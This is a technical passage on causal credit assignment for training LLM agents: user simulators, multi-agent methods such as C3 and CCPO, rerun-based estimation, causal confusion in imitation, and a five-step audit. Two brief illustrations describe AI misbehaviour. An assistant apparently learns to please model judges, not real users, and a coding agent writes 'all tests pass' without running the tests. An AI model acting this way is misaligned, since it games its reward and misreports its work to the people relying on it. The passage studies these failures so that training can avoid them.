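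| Effect of asking | +30 points | −10 points |

Sampling more futures reduces the noise in the estimate but doesn't correct the simulator's errors. A thousand samples would give the trainer a very precise estimate of +30 points, and training on that estimate would still make the assistant worse for real users.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users to test how much the choice of simulator matters. One simulator was an ordinary model prompted to play a person. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Everything else stayed the same, including the judges that scored the conversations. They used GRPO to give each reply the score of its whole conversation, so the experiment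 did not test the sampling of several futures.

The researchers then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The table shows how often people preferred each trained assistant to the untrained one, and the scores out of 100 that model judges gave it when it talked to each simulator.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with user model trained on human messages | Preferred by people |
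|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with user model based on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-playing user simulator raised its score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. Testing it only with that simulator would have shown a large improvement that didn't carry over to real users.

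Testing with a more realistic simulator shows part of the problem. The same assistant gained only 12 points and fell further behind the other trained assistant. Even a 12-point gain would suggest real progress, but people noticed no improvement, possibly because the assistant had learned to please the model judges. A better simulated user can't fix that. The human study also covered only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered a wider range.

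Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-playing user simulator more realistic by starting from a real person's first message and giving the simulator a personality. Each change improved the trained assistant on a benchmark built from real conversations. The trained assistant beat the untrained one 61% of the time with both changes and 55% with neither, but training with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages raised this to 68%. Using a larger model as the simulator clearly helped only when it was fine-tuned on human messages, which suggests that the data about people mattered more than the simulator's general ability.

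CollabLLM also used a role-playing user, but these findings don't contradict its results. Its simulator copied the style of the user's earlier messages and was instructed to show typical user behaviour, while Suh and colleagues tested only their simplest role-playing user with people. The two studies also used different models, rewards and baselines.

The simulator's errors can accumulate over a conversation. When the researchers tested assistants with the user model based on human messages, the gap between the assistant trained with that model and the one trained with a role-playing user grew in later turns. To limit this, they suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns. CollabLLM's short window also limits simulated turns, but it will miss effects that take longer to appear.

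### Holding the rest of the team fixed

Similar questions arose earlier in research on teams of game-playing agents. When a team shares one reward, an agent that contributes nothing gets the same credit as one that does all the work. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an early alternative called difference rewards, which gives each agent the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent.

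COMA, from *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), compares the agent's action with its own alternatives instead of removing the agent. For agent i, the credit is:

credit = Q(s, all the actual actions) − the sum over i's possible actions a′ of πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, a′ and the others' actual actions)

The second term is the expected result if agent i chose again according to its policy while its teammates kept their actions. It is a valid baseline because it doesn't depend on the action that agent i actually took. COMA predicts all the values of Q with a single critic, which receives every agent's action during training, so it never has to replay the game. In battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA learned faster and finished with better results than other methods of its type.

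Applying COMA to language models raises two problems. First, an agent in a game may have a dozen possible moves, but a language model can write too many different messages to list, so the trainer has to sample alternatives. Second, language models often work in sequence, with one reading what another wrote. If the trainer replaced a planner's message but kept the solver's finished answer, the score would not change and the planner would always get zero credit. The trainer therefore has to hold the solver's policy fixed and have the solver write a new answer in response to the replacement message.

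### A useless planner and a successful solver

Suppose a planner writes a plan for a question and a solver reads it and answers. The planner produces three kinds of plan:

| Plan | How often | Solver's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 20% | 90% |
| Restates the question | 50% | 70% |
| Misleading | 30% | 40% |

The team succeeds 65% of the time. The solver would succeed 70% of the time without any plan, so restating the question neither helps nor harms it.

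In one episode, the planner restates the question and the solver answers correctly. With a baseline of 0.65, a shared reward gives both agents 1 − 0.65 = +0.35. If the trainer instead replaces each message with others from the same agent, and reruns the solver often enough to remove the noise, the credits are:

planner: 0.70 − 0.65 = +0.05

solver: 1 − 0.70 = +0.30

These add up to the 0.35 that each agent got under the shared reward. Like whole-episode credit for turns, the shared reward is noisy but right on average. Over many episodes, restating the question earns the planner an average of 0.7 × 0.35 − 0.3 × 0.65 = +0.05, the same as under replacement.

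It may seem odd that a useless plan earns positive credit. It does so because the planner's other plans are often misleading. The answer changes if the trainer replaces the plan with something else:

| Actual plan | Replaced by the planner's usual plans | Replaced by no plan | Replaced by a useful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +0.25 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Restates the question | +0.05 | 0 | −0.20 |
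| Misleading | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Average | 0 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The right replacement depends on the decision. Comparing a plan with the planner's usual plans shows which plans it should write more often. Removing the plan tests whether the team needs a planner at all, and the average of −0.05 means this team would do better without one. Comparison with the planner's usual plans can't show this, because those credits always average to zero. Replacing the plan with a useful one measures how far the planner falls short of a good planner.

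The three columns differ only by a constant, so training the planner on this question with any of them changes it in the same direction on average. The constant matters if the trainer compares credit between agents or discards messages whose credit is zero.

All these numbers also depend on the solver. If it learns to succeed 95% of the time with any plan, every plan will be worth the same and the planner will learn nothing more from this question.

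### C3: replacing one message and rerunning the rest

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies replacement to teams of language models. Its method, C3, keeps everything the team wrote before a chosen message fixed and samples several alternatives from the same agent. The later agents then respond to each alternative and finish the task. C3 credits a message with the average result of its continuations minus a baseline, which is the average result of the other alternatives. Because the baseline excludes the message being credited and alternatives may repeat, the credit equals the ordinary advantage on average.

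The main experiments used a Reasoner, which plans, and an Actor, which writes the answer. For each mathematics problem, C3 sampled two plans and four answers to each. Suppose three of the four answers succeed after plan X and one succeeds after plan Y:

| | Credit for the plan | Credit for a correct answer | Credit for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
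| Plan Y | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

A shared reward with the group average as its baseline would give +0.50 to every message that led to a correct answer, including plan Y the one time the Actor succeeded despite it. C3 instead discourages plan Y and gives the Actor extra credit for that success.

C3 also requires generating less text. Its two plans and eight answers make 10 messages, while eight separate episodes would need 16. In one comparison, it used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO that relies on a critic.

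The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. MAGRPO is a version of GRPO that gives every message in an episode the same credit. The short-answer results are averages over five training runs, and the long-answer results come from one trained team per method.

| Method | Up to 512 tokens per message | Up to 2,048 tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 88.5% |
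| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0%, before training collapsed |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% |

With answers limited to 512 tokens, C3's 8-point lead over MAGRPO is large and consistent across training runs. But when allowed longer answers, the untrained team did better than any team trained under the shorter limit. Much of the lead may therefore reflect how well each method taught the agents to fit their work into that limit. With longer answers, C3 beat MAPPO by only 0.6 points on MATH500, though it led by 2.8 points on another set of competition problems.

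Chen and colleagues also checked whether C3 ranked alternative plans correctly. They compared its rankings, based on four continuations per plan, with rankings from 16 new continuations. The correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between rankings from two separate sets of 16. A critic trained on C3's data reached only 0.29.

Rankings became much less reliable in longer chains. The researchers split each message's four continuations in half and ranked the messages using each half. For the first message, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Reliability fell mainly because different first messages led to nearly the same success rate in the ten-agent chain, where the first agent only restated the problem. Four continuations were far too few to detect such small differences.

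C3's guarantee requires that the record contain everything that affects what happens next, or that the trainer resample any random events the record leaves out. The experiments met this requirement easily because each agent read only the question and earlier messages. A team that includes a person can't meet it, because no transcript records everything the person remembers or intends.

### CCPO: removing the planner

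CCPO, from Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, removes an agent's message instead of replacing it. A Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a mathematics problem. To credit the Thinker, the trainer has the current Solver answer the same question alone:

Thinker's credit = the team's result − the Solver's result alone

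If both attempts succeed, the credit is zero. Li and colleagues argue that this stops the Thinker from free-riding, or earning credit for successes it did nothing to bring about.

The later steps of the calculation largely undo this. The trainer rescales the credits and then standardises them within each group of four attempts at a question. Suppose the team succeeds in three of four attempts and the Solver succeeds alone every time. The raw credits are 0, 0, 0 and −1. Standardising turns these into +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure, the same values GRPO would give with a shared reward. The Thinker still gets positive credit for successes that the Solver could have achieved alone.

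When the Solver gets mixed results on its own, those results add noise to the update without changing its average direction, because they don't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Subtracting them can provably make the update less noisy than using no baseline, but GRPO already uses the group average as a baseline. In the planner example, subtracting just one of these results would nearly double the variance, from 0.23 to 0.44.

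Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so CCPO trains it on a mix of the team's result and the result the Solver gets alone. CCPO gives the team's result more weight when the Thinker has recently been helpful. Any gain over a shared reward might come from this mix, or from CCPO giving some questions more weight than others, rather than from better credit for the Thinker.

The gains were small and mixed. The table compares CCPO with a shared reward, using GRPO for both.

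| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the large swings in its scores amount to four to six answers. Each score comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the Solver's attempts alone. With a different training algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 84.4% on MATH500 using CCPO and 87.0% using a shared reward.

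Removing the Thinker's message at test time from three of the teams trained with CCPO lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 4.6 points for the smallest model and by about 1.5 points for the other two. The Solvers used the Thinker's reasoning, but they didn't need it for most of the questions they got right.

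## Checking that an estimate is a causal effect

A higher success rate after training doesn't show that a method credited the right actions. HCAPO raised scores even though its formula favours predictable actions over decisive ones, and a method can also raise scores by making training more stable or supplying more data. To judge a claim of causal credit, a reader has to examine how the trainer obtained the estimates and check some of them against reruns.

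### When reruns identify an effect

Zhang defines an action's effect as the average result after that action minus the average result after an alternative, where both start from the same state. He proves that the average difference between paired reruns is an unbiased estimate of this effect under four conditions:

- Before each run, the trainer restores everything that affects what happens next.
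- Both actions are possible in that state and have a consistent meaning.
- The same policy finishes both branches within the same time limit, and the same verifier scores them.
- Chance events follow the same probabilities in both branches, whether or not the branches share random draws.

The proof applies only to the comparison the trainer declared, so two papers that use different alternatives can assign different credit to the same action and both be correct.

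### Two worlds with the same logs

Without restored states, it may be impossible to tell from logs even whether an action helps or hurts. Zhang's hidden-coin example proves this, and a software upgrade can illustrate it.

Suppose engineers upgrade a program on many machines. Half the machines store data in an old format and half in a new one. The engineers can see which format each machine uses, so they run a conversion script before upgrading the old-format machines and skip it on the others. Every upgrade succeeds. The logs record whether the engineers ran the script and whether the upgrade succeeded, but not the format.

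In World A, the script is harmless and old-format machines need it. In World B, the upgraded program can read both formats, but the script corrupts data that is already in the new format.

| | World A, script | World A, no script | World B, script | World B, no script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old format | Success (logged) | Failure | Success (logged) | Success |
| New format | Success | Success (logged) | Failure | Success (logged) |
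| Success rate | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The script's effect is +1/2 in World A and −1/2 in World B, but the two worlds produce identical logs, so collecting more logs wouldn't help tell them apart. An agent that can't see the format should always run the script in World A and never in World B. If it imitates the logs, it will run the script half the time and succeed on 75% of machines in either world.

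Statistical methods for estimating effects from logs need two conditions. Exchangeability means that among cases that look the same in the logs, the choice of action is unrelated to how well each action would have worked. Positivity means that each action is sometimes taken in every group of cases that look the same. The engineers' logs violate exchangeability because the format, which the logs don't record, determined both which action the engineers took and what the other action would have done. Recording the format would fix this but violate positivity, because the engineers always ran the script on old-format machines and never on new-format ones.

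The engineers can tell World A from World B by running the script on ten machines chosen at random. All ten upgrades will succeed in World A, but the chance of that in World B is 1 in 1,024. They can also copy each machine and try both actions. In World A, the difference between the two results is 1 on old-format machines and 0 on new-format ones, which averages +1/2. In World B, the differences are 0 and −1, which average −1/2. The engineers don't need to know the format as long as the copy preserves it.

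### Four grades of evidence

Zhang sorts claims about credit into four grades according to what supports them. Placing a particular method takes some judgement, but the main families fit roughly as follows:

| Grade | Basis of the estimate | Examples | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored intervention | Real reruns from a restored state | CRR, TWICE, C3 | Whether the restored state is complete |
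| Observational comparison | Ordinary episodes, with exchangeability and positivity | GiGPO, RTMC | Whether matched states hide different facts |
| Model-relative counterfactual | A simulation of what would have happened | CollabLLM's simulated users | Whether the simulator behaves like the real thing |
| Prediction or proxy | A score that tends to go with success | PPO's critic, HCAPO | Whether the scores agree with reruns |

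Whole-episode credit from fresh episodes is an observational comparison, but its causal interpretation is unusually well supported because the model samples its actions at random. This sampling provides exchangeability, as well as positivity for every action the policy sometimes takes.

The grades concern bias, not noise, so one rerun in CRR is evidence of the highest grade even though it is often wrong about the decision it tests. A critic may train an agent better than a few reruns if its predictions are good. Zhang accepts that estimates of any grade can be useful if the claim doesn't go beyond the evidence. A trainer can strengthen a claim based on a critic by showing that the critic's predictions match the results of reruns on a sample of decisions.

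### Causal confusion in demonstrations

In the upgrade example, the logs leave out an important fact. Extra information can also mislead a model that learns from demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the camera shows the dashboard, the recordings include a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's behaviour very well, but on the road it can't make the model start braking, because the light stays off until the model brakes.

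They tested this problem on two simulated control tasks, driving a car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop, and on three Atari games. For each task they trained two policies on the same demonstrations with the same kind of network. One policy could also see the previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. Both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. But the policy that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other policy but played worse.

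An earlier study of driving in a realistic video game found a similar result. A model that saw the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99), but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Low error on held-out demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned why the expert acted.

To find the misleading inputs, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could ignore any chosen set of inputs. They then ran it with different sets ignored and favoured the choices that earned high rewards. On the two control tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also helped on those tasks, but not on the Atari games.

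Language model agents have many chances to make this mistake, because their context includes their own earlier actions. Suppose expert programmers run their tests, then write "all tests pass" just before submitting their code. A model trained on their transcripts may learn to submit after writing that sentence, whether or not it ran the tests.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A related mistake arises when the expert knows something that the imitator doesn't. Ortega and colleagues studied it in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), and Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues explain it with a five-armed slot machine in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022). One arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

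In the expert's records, each pull is a clue to which arm is best. An imitator trained on those records learns to use the clue, so when it acts for itself, it treats its own pulls as clues too. But it knew nothing when it chose its first arm. The table shows what happens after that first pull, if the imitator has learned to predict the expert perfectly:

| | Chance that this arm is best, from the payout alone | Chance the imitator infers | Pulls it again, from the payout alone | Imitator pulls it again |
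|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a win | 43% | 82% | 31% | 51% |
| After a loss | 8% | 33% | 14% | 27% |

The imitator picks each arm 20% of the time on its first pull. After a loss, it pulls the same arm again 27% of the time, even though the loss is evidence against that arm.

The mistake is largest when the expert's actions reveal a lot and the environment reveals little. Vuorio and colleagues mention Ortega and colleagues' argument that the mistake can also cause delusions in language models. For example, a support worker who can see a customer's account may write that the customer's card has expired. A model trained on such messages, but without access to the account, may write the same sentence as a guess and then continue the conversation as if it were established.

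The expert can correct this by saying what to do in situations that the imitator has reached on its own. In those situations, the imitator's earlier choices give no information about which arm is best, so it learns to stop using them as clues. Vuorio and colleagues avoid the need for an expert by training a second model on the imitator's own exploration. This model learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds.

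### What fresh episodes fix

Reinforcement learning on fresh episodes removes the bias in all these examples, because the agent chooses its actions using only what it can see. An agent that can't see a machine's format will run the script on both old and new machines, so the results will reflect the script's average effect. An agent that keeps pulling a losing arm will earn less, so training will make it pull that arm less often.

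This works only if the agent sometimes tries the better action. A driving model that brakes only when the brake light is on may never brake, so its new episodes would contain no braking to reward. Habits learned by imitation can therefore survive later reinforcement learning, even when that learning is unbiased.

Fresh episodes also can't supply missing information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which the right action depends on whether an odd number of three positions around a car are occupied. A human driver can tell from the sound of horns and always succeeds. A model without a microphone can still match the driver if it sees all three positions. If it has no side camera and so can't see all three, it succeeds half the time whatever it does. Fresh episodes would correctly show that neither action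 is better on average given what the model can see.

### Text, decoder and environment

Papers that rerun episodes may restore the earlier state in any of three ways, or in some combination of them:

- Refeeding the text means that the model reads the transcript again up to the branching point.
- Resuming the decoder means that the trainer reloads the model's saved intermediate calculations, known as the key-value cache. If the branches are to share luck, the trainer also restores the random-number generator.
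- Restoring the environment means that the trainer brings back files, running programs, databases and anything else outside the model.

With perfect arithmetic, feeding the text back into the model would be equivalent to resuming the decoder, because the saved calculations for each token never depend on later tokens (*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, 2026). Real computers round their results, and the rounding can differ when the model processes a long text in one block instead of generating it token by token. Occasionally a tiny difference changes which token the model picks, and the rest of the episode then diverges.

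*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measured how much this affects credit for single tokens. In 636 cases with a 7-billion-parameter model, refeeding the text gave a different estimate from resuming the decoder 33.8% of the time, and the opposite sign 3.9% of the time. But two resumed runs also differed from each other 15.1% of the time and had opposite signs 1.1% of the time, so refeeding accounts for about 19 of the 34 percentage points of disagreement.

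Other tests found no difference. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), each of six models produced the same 30 tokens with and without a cache, though these outputs were very short and the model always chose its most probable token. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) reports that rebuilding the cache incrementally, as in ordinary generation, exactly reproduced both the original cache and the continuation in all 12 states tested. A trainer who can't save the cache may therefore be able to rebuild it exactly, though processing would be slower.

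There is no obvious reason for rounding errors to favour one action over another, so refeeding probably has little effect on an average over many reruns. It matters more for coupled branches, which stop benefiting from shared randomness once they diverge, and for claims about what would have happened in one particular episode.

A badly restored environment is more serious, because it can bias the average. If a coding agent has already renamed a file and the trainer doesn't undo the change, a rerun that looks for the old name will fail even if its plan is good. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this bias in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*. If imperfect restoration changes the probabilities of what happens in each branch by at most 2% in total, the estimated effect can be wrong by up to 4 percentage points, which is nearly as large as many of the effects a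 trainer wants to measure.

In their own experiments, they compared restored states with the originals byte by byte and checked that the same action produced the same next observation. They found no mismatches in 39,936 restorations across two sets of questions, which puts the mismatch rate for each set below about 1 in 6,000 with 95% confidence. The check covered only the parts of the state they had listed, and they ran it with a local search tool that always returned the same results for the same query.

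### Alternatives that make sense

An accurate rerun is of little use if the alternative isn't something the agent might sensibly do. Suppose a trainer changes "read" to "write" in a tool call and changes nothing else. The new call may fail because it has no text to write, and the original token then gets credit for avoiding a mistake the agent would never have made. If the model instead rewrites everything after the changed token, the call will probably make sense, but the measured effect will include the effect of the new arguments as well as the new token.

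The same token can also mean different things in different situations. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. They ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion and option 2 had been to face the animal. A method that reuses the random numbers behind the original token makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although its first choice was cautious.

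One proposal is to describe the action by its meaning, such as "cautious", and carry that meaning over to the new scene. In one test, GPT-2-XL was altered to write biographies of women instead of men, and both methods were used to estimate how 250 existing biographies would have continued. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token method and 4% with the meaning-based method. The difference is partly by design, since the meaning-based method explicitly preserves the profession.

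Pona and colleagues study how an agent would behave in a different situation, not how to assign credit for training. But their example shows why coupling may work poorly when menus change, and why a whole tool call or turn is usually a better unit of action than a token.

The way the trainer chooses the alternative can also mislead training, even if every measured effect is correct. Suppose a helper model reads the agent's query and proposes another in the same style. For a narrow query that succeeds 60% of the time, it proposes an even narrower one that succeeds 70% of the time. For a broad query that succeeds 40% of the time, it proposes an even broader one that succeeds 20% of the time. The narrow query gets a credit of −0.1 and the broad one +0.2, so training favours the worse query. Meng and colleagues avoid this by basing the choice of alternative only on what came before the action.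 When they let the choice depend on the action, accuracy on one set of questions fell by 1.5 points.

### Correcting predictions with reruns

Meng and colleagues' full method, PCCC-RL, predicts the credit for every action and uses a random sample of reruns to correct the predictions. Let d be the predicted credit, D the difference between the paired reruns, and q the chance that the trainer reruns the decision:

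credit = d + (D − d) / q for a decision with reruns, and d otherwise

Suppose the prediction is +0.2 for a search that has no effect, and the trainer reruns it a quarter of the time. When the trainer doesn't rerun the search, the credit is +0.2. When the trainer does, D averages zero, so the credit averages 0.2 − 0.2 / 0.25 = −0.6. The overall average is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0, which matches the search's true effect. A better prediction makes the credit less noisy, but it can't remove the random variation in the reruns.

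To test the estimates, the researchers built an artificial task small enough that they could calculate every effect exactly. The table covers 2,000 decisions in this task. The update error is the squared error in the direction of a whole training update, relative to the size of the correct update.

| Estimate | Typical error in credit | Correct sign | Update error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.116 | 83.6% | 0.098 |
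| Reruns only | 0.069 | 91.9% | 0.074 |
| Both, with equal chances of a rerun | 0.065 | 95.3% | 0.073 |
| Both, with targeted reruns | 0.067 | 94.4% | 0.068 |

The figures for credit and sign are averages over 256 repetitions of the procedure for each decision, while training uses only one. These averages show that the corrected estimates have little bias, but the credit in any single update has the wrong sign much more often than the averages do. Lower bias doesn't guarantee a better update. A version without the correction had the smallest update error, at 0.056, although it got the sign right only 88.1% of the time. In full training, this version did worse than the complete method.

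The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent on questions that require several linked facts. An answer counted as correct only if the agent also identified all the supporting evidence. Each method generated the same number of tokens. The table shows averages over eight training runs.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 29.5% |
| Similar reruns, without the correction during updates | 52.5% | 33.0% |
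| C3, adapted to one agent | 55.8% | 35.9% |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7% | 36.8% |

PCCC-RL beat the method with similar reruns in all eight pairs of runs on both sets. Meng and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, in which both kinds of update started from the same model and used the same records. After one update, PCCC-RL was ahead by 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, but both 95% intervals included zero. The benefit may be too small to detect after one update, or it may depend on the different episodes each method collects as training continues.

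All of these estimates also depend on the verifier, because reruns can show that an action raised the verifier's score but not that the score was correct. When the researchers made 20% of the verifier's training labels wrong, accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 36.8% to 30.2%.

### An audit in five steps

To begin the audit, the trainer should state what the credit measures: the unit of action, the alternatives and their probabilities, and the policy that finishes each branch. A claim about an action's effect has no clear meaning without a stated alternative. For the film agent, the trainer might write "one complete search query, compared with another query sampled from the current policy, with the current policy making all later choices". Zhang proposes a standard form, the CA-ID Card, which also covers what the restored state contains, how many times the trainer repeated each branch, and what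 evidence would count against the claim.

The trainer should then restore a state and take the original action again. If the branches are meant to share all random draws, any difference in the results is replay noise. With fresh draws, individual results will differ, but the reruns should succeed as often as the original episodes. A lower success rate suggests that the restored state is incomplete. This test could help explain why CRR's original actions did better than their alternatives by an average of 0.18. With 1,000 decisions chosen without regard to their results, the difference between the original and rerun success rates would have a standard error of at most about 0.022, so a restoration fault that accounted for most of the 0.18 would be obvious.

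The third step is to take a random sample of decisions from training and rerun each one many times. With 128 runs per action and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the estimated effect is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 128 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 128) ≈ 0.06

The 95% interval is therefore about 0.12 on either side of the estimate. The table shows what this means for effects of different sizes:

| True effect | Reference estimate has the wrong sign | Interval excludes zero on the correct side |
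|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21% | 12% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.20 | Less than 0.1% | 90% |

Even with 256 runs for one decision, the trainer usually can't be confident about the sign of an effect of 0.05. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 770 runs per action. To check only whether the credit is biased on average, the trainer should spread the runs over more decisions. Two runs per action at 500 decisions, or 2,000 runs in total, give a standard error of about 0.022 for the average effect.

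The trainer can then report how often the method's credit has the wrong sign, counting zeros separately so that ties don't make the method look better than it is, as they did for TWICE. Even a perfect method would appear wrong 21% of the time on decisions with a true effect of 0.05, because the reference estimates are noisy. Excluding decisions with small estimated effects helps less than it seems to, because a decision with no effect still has a 42% chance of an estimate above 0.05 or below -0.05. It is safer to choose the decisions using half of the runs and determine their signs using the other half.

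The wrong-sign rate needs a confidence interval too. If 7% of 200 independent decisions have the wrong sign, the 95% interval is roughly 3.5% to 10.5%. Decisions from the same task are often related, which makes the correct interval wider, so the trainer should calculate it by resampling whole tasks.

The last step is to compare training methods at equal compute, including the compute used to restore states, read prompts and run the verifier. Matching the number of generated tokens isn't enough, because at the same token count PCCC-RL used about 14% more compute than an ordinary baseline without reruns. The ranking of the methods can also change with the budget. At the largest budget that all the methods reached on MuSiQue, PCCC-RL scored 36.8%, the adapted C3 scored 37.6%, and a version of PCCC-RL with equal chances of a rerun scored 39.5%. These scores varied by more than 3 points between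 runs, so the order is uncertain, but they are no evidence that PCCC-RL was ahead at that budget.

The comparison should include a control that uses the same reruns but assigns credit to the wrong actions. If an agent learns just as well from the wrong credit, the benefit must come from something other than knowing which actions mattered. Meng and colleagues shuffled the measured differences among actions of the same type and trained for one update. Shuffling reduced the average gain from 0.57 points to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.53 to 0.16 on MuSiQue, though the gains varied widely between runs.

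## Deciding whether the extra estimation is worth its cost

Estimating an action's effect may be a poor use of computing power even when the estimate is accurate, because a trainer could use the same processor time for more episodes, better tasks or a stricter verifier. For many agents, one of these would help more.

### The case for using outcomes alone

Whole-episode credit is right on average, so more episodes make it more accurate. New episodes also take the agent to new tasks and states instead of returning it to old ones, as reruns do. GRPO doesn't need saved machine states, a second model or a rule for choosing which decisions to evaluate, each of which can introduce bias.

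Training on outcomes alone can also teach an agent to solve new tasks. One test of this is Pass@K, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K attempts. If training only made the model repeat its existing solutions more reliably, the untrained model would catch up as K grew. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), models trained with GRPO stayed ahead of their untrained versions as K grew, as did models trained with PPO and GiGPO. This suggests that agents can gain new abilities without separate credit for each turn, though it doesn't rank the three methods.

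One practical problem with whole-episode training is that large computing clusters often interrupt a model in the middle of a response. DeepSeek points out in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that restarting interrupted responses from scratch would bias the model towards short ones, which are more likely to finish. If half of all responses are short and finish 90% of the time, and half are long and finish 35% of the time, then 72% of the finished responses will be short. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving each token as the model generates it and resuming from the last one saved. Reruns would also need to save tokens and resume this way.

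### Recovering step rewards from totals

There is also a theoretical argument for outcome feedback. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from recorded episodes where the trainer sees only the total reward needs no more data than learning from episodes with a reward for every step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

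Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the rewards in each episode add up to the observed total.
2. Use this function to fill in the missing step rewards.
3. Train a policy on the completed records with any standard method.

With high probability, the error in a policy's estimated total reward is at most a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M / δ) / n)

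Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of episodes, M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the evaluated policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded policy did.

When many recorded episodes pass through the same state, their earlier parts combine with many different later parts, so errors in the fitted rewards before and after that state can't keep cancelling unless they are nearly constant. This limits the risk that errors cancel in the recorded episodes and then mislead a new policy, as could happen if the function gave one step 0.3 too much and a later step 0.3 too little.

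The problem with this argument for language model agents is that states rarely repeat. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two actions, the recorded policy chose at random, and the best policy always picks the first action. If the state at each turn doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is only 2. But if the state includes the whole transcript, the recorded policy reaches the last state of the best episode and acts correctly there once in 2²⁰ attempts, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and coverage of whole episodes are essentially the same when a model appends tokens to its own context. Step rewards wouldn't solve this, because learning from them also requires coverage.

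Episode length could matter too. To keep the bound constant, the number of episodes must grow with the cube of the length H, so going from 5 steps to 20 requires 64 times as many episodes. The bound is an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove these factors.

The theorem also doesn't compare outcomes with reruns, which provide new evidence from states the trainer chose. If an agent's only reward is a final test result, every earlier step has a reward of zero, so a record of each step's reward contains the same information as a record of the final result. The theorem is more relevant to whether a developer should pay people to grade each step.

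Outcome feedback can be much worse than step-by-step rewards when the agent has to explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method for problems with good coverage, but it also presents a two-step problem where the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward if the agent sees only the total. If the agent sees a reward after each step, the growth is roughly quadratic. That problem also has hidden step rewards, so the result doesn't apply directly to an agent with a single pass-or-fail test.

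### Why advantages make better rewards than success rates

Jia and colleagues' other main result supports using reruns. A trainer can use reruns to estimate Q or the advantage for each action under some fixed policy, then train the agent to maximise the sum of these estimates. The researchers prove that exact advantages lead to the best policy, whichever fixed policy they come from, but that Q can lead to a worse one.

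For example, suppose a search agent opens either an encyclopaedia or an archive. The fixed policy chooses between them at random. It succeeds 90% of the time with the encyclopaedia and 10% with the archive, because it picks the right document there only one time in ten. An agent that always picked the right document would always succeed.

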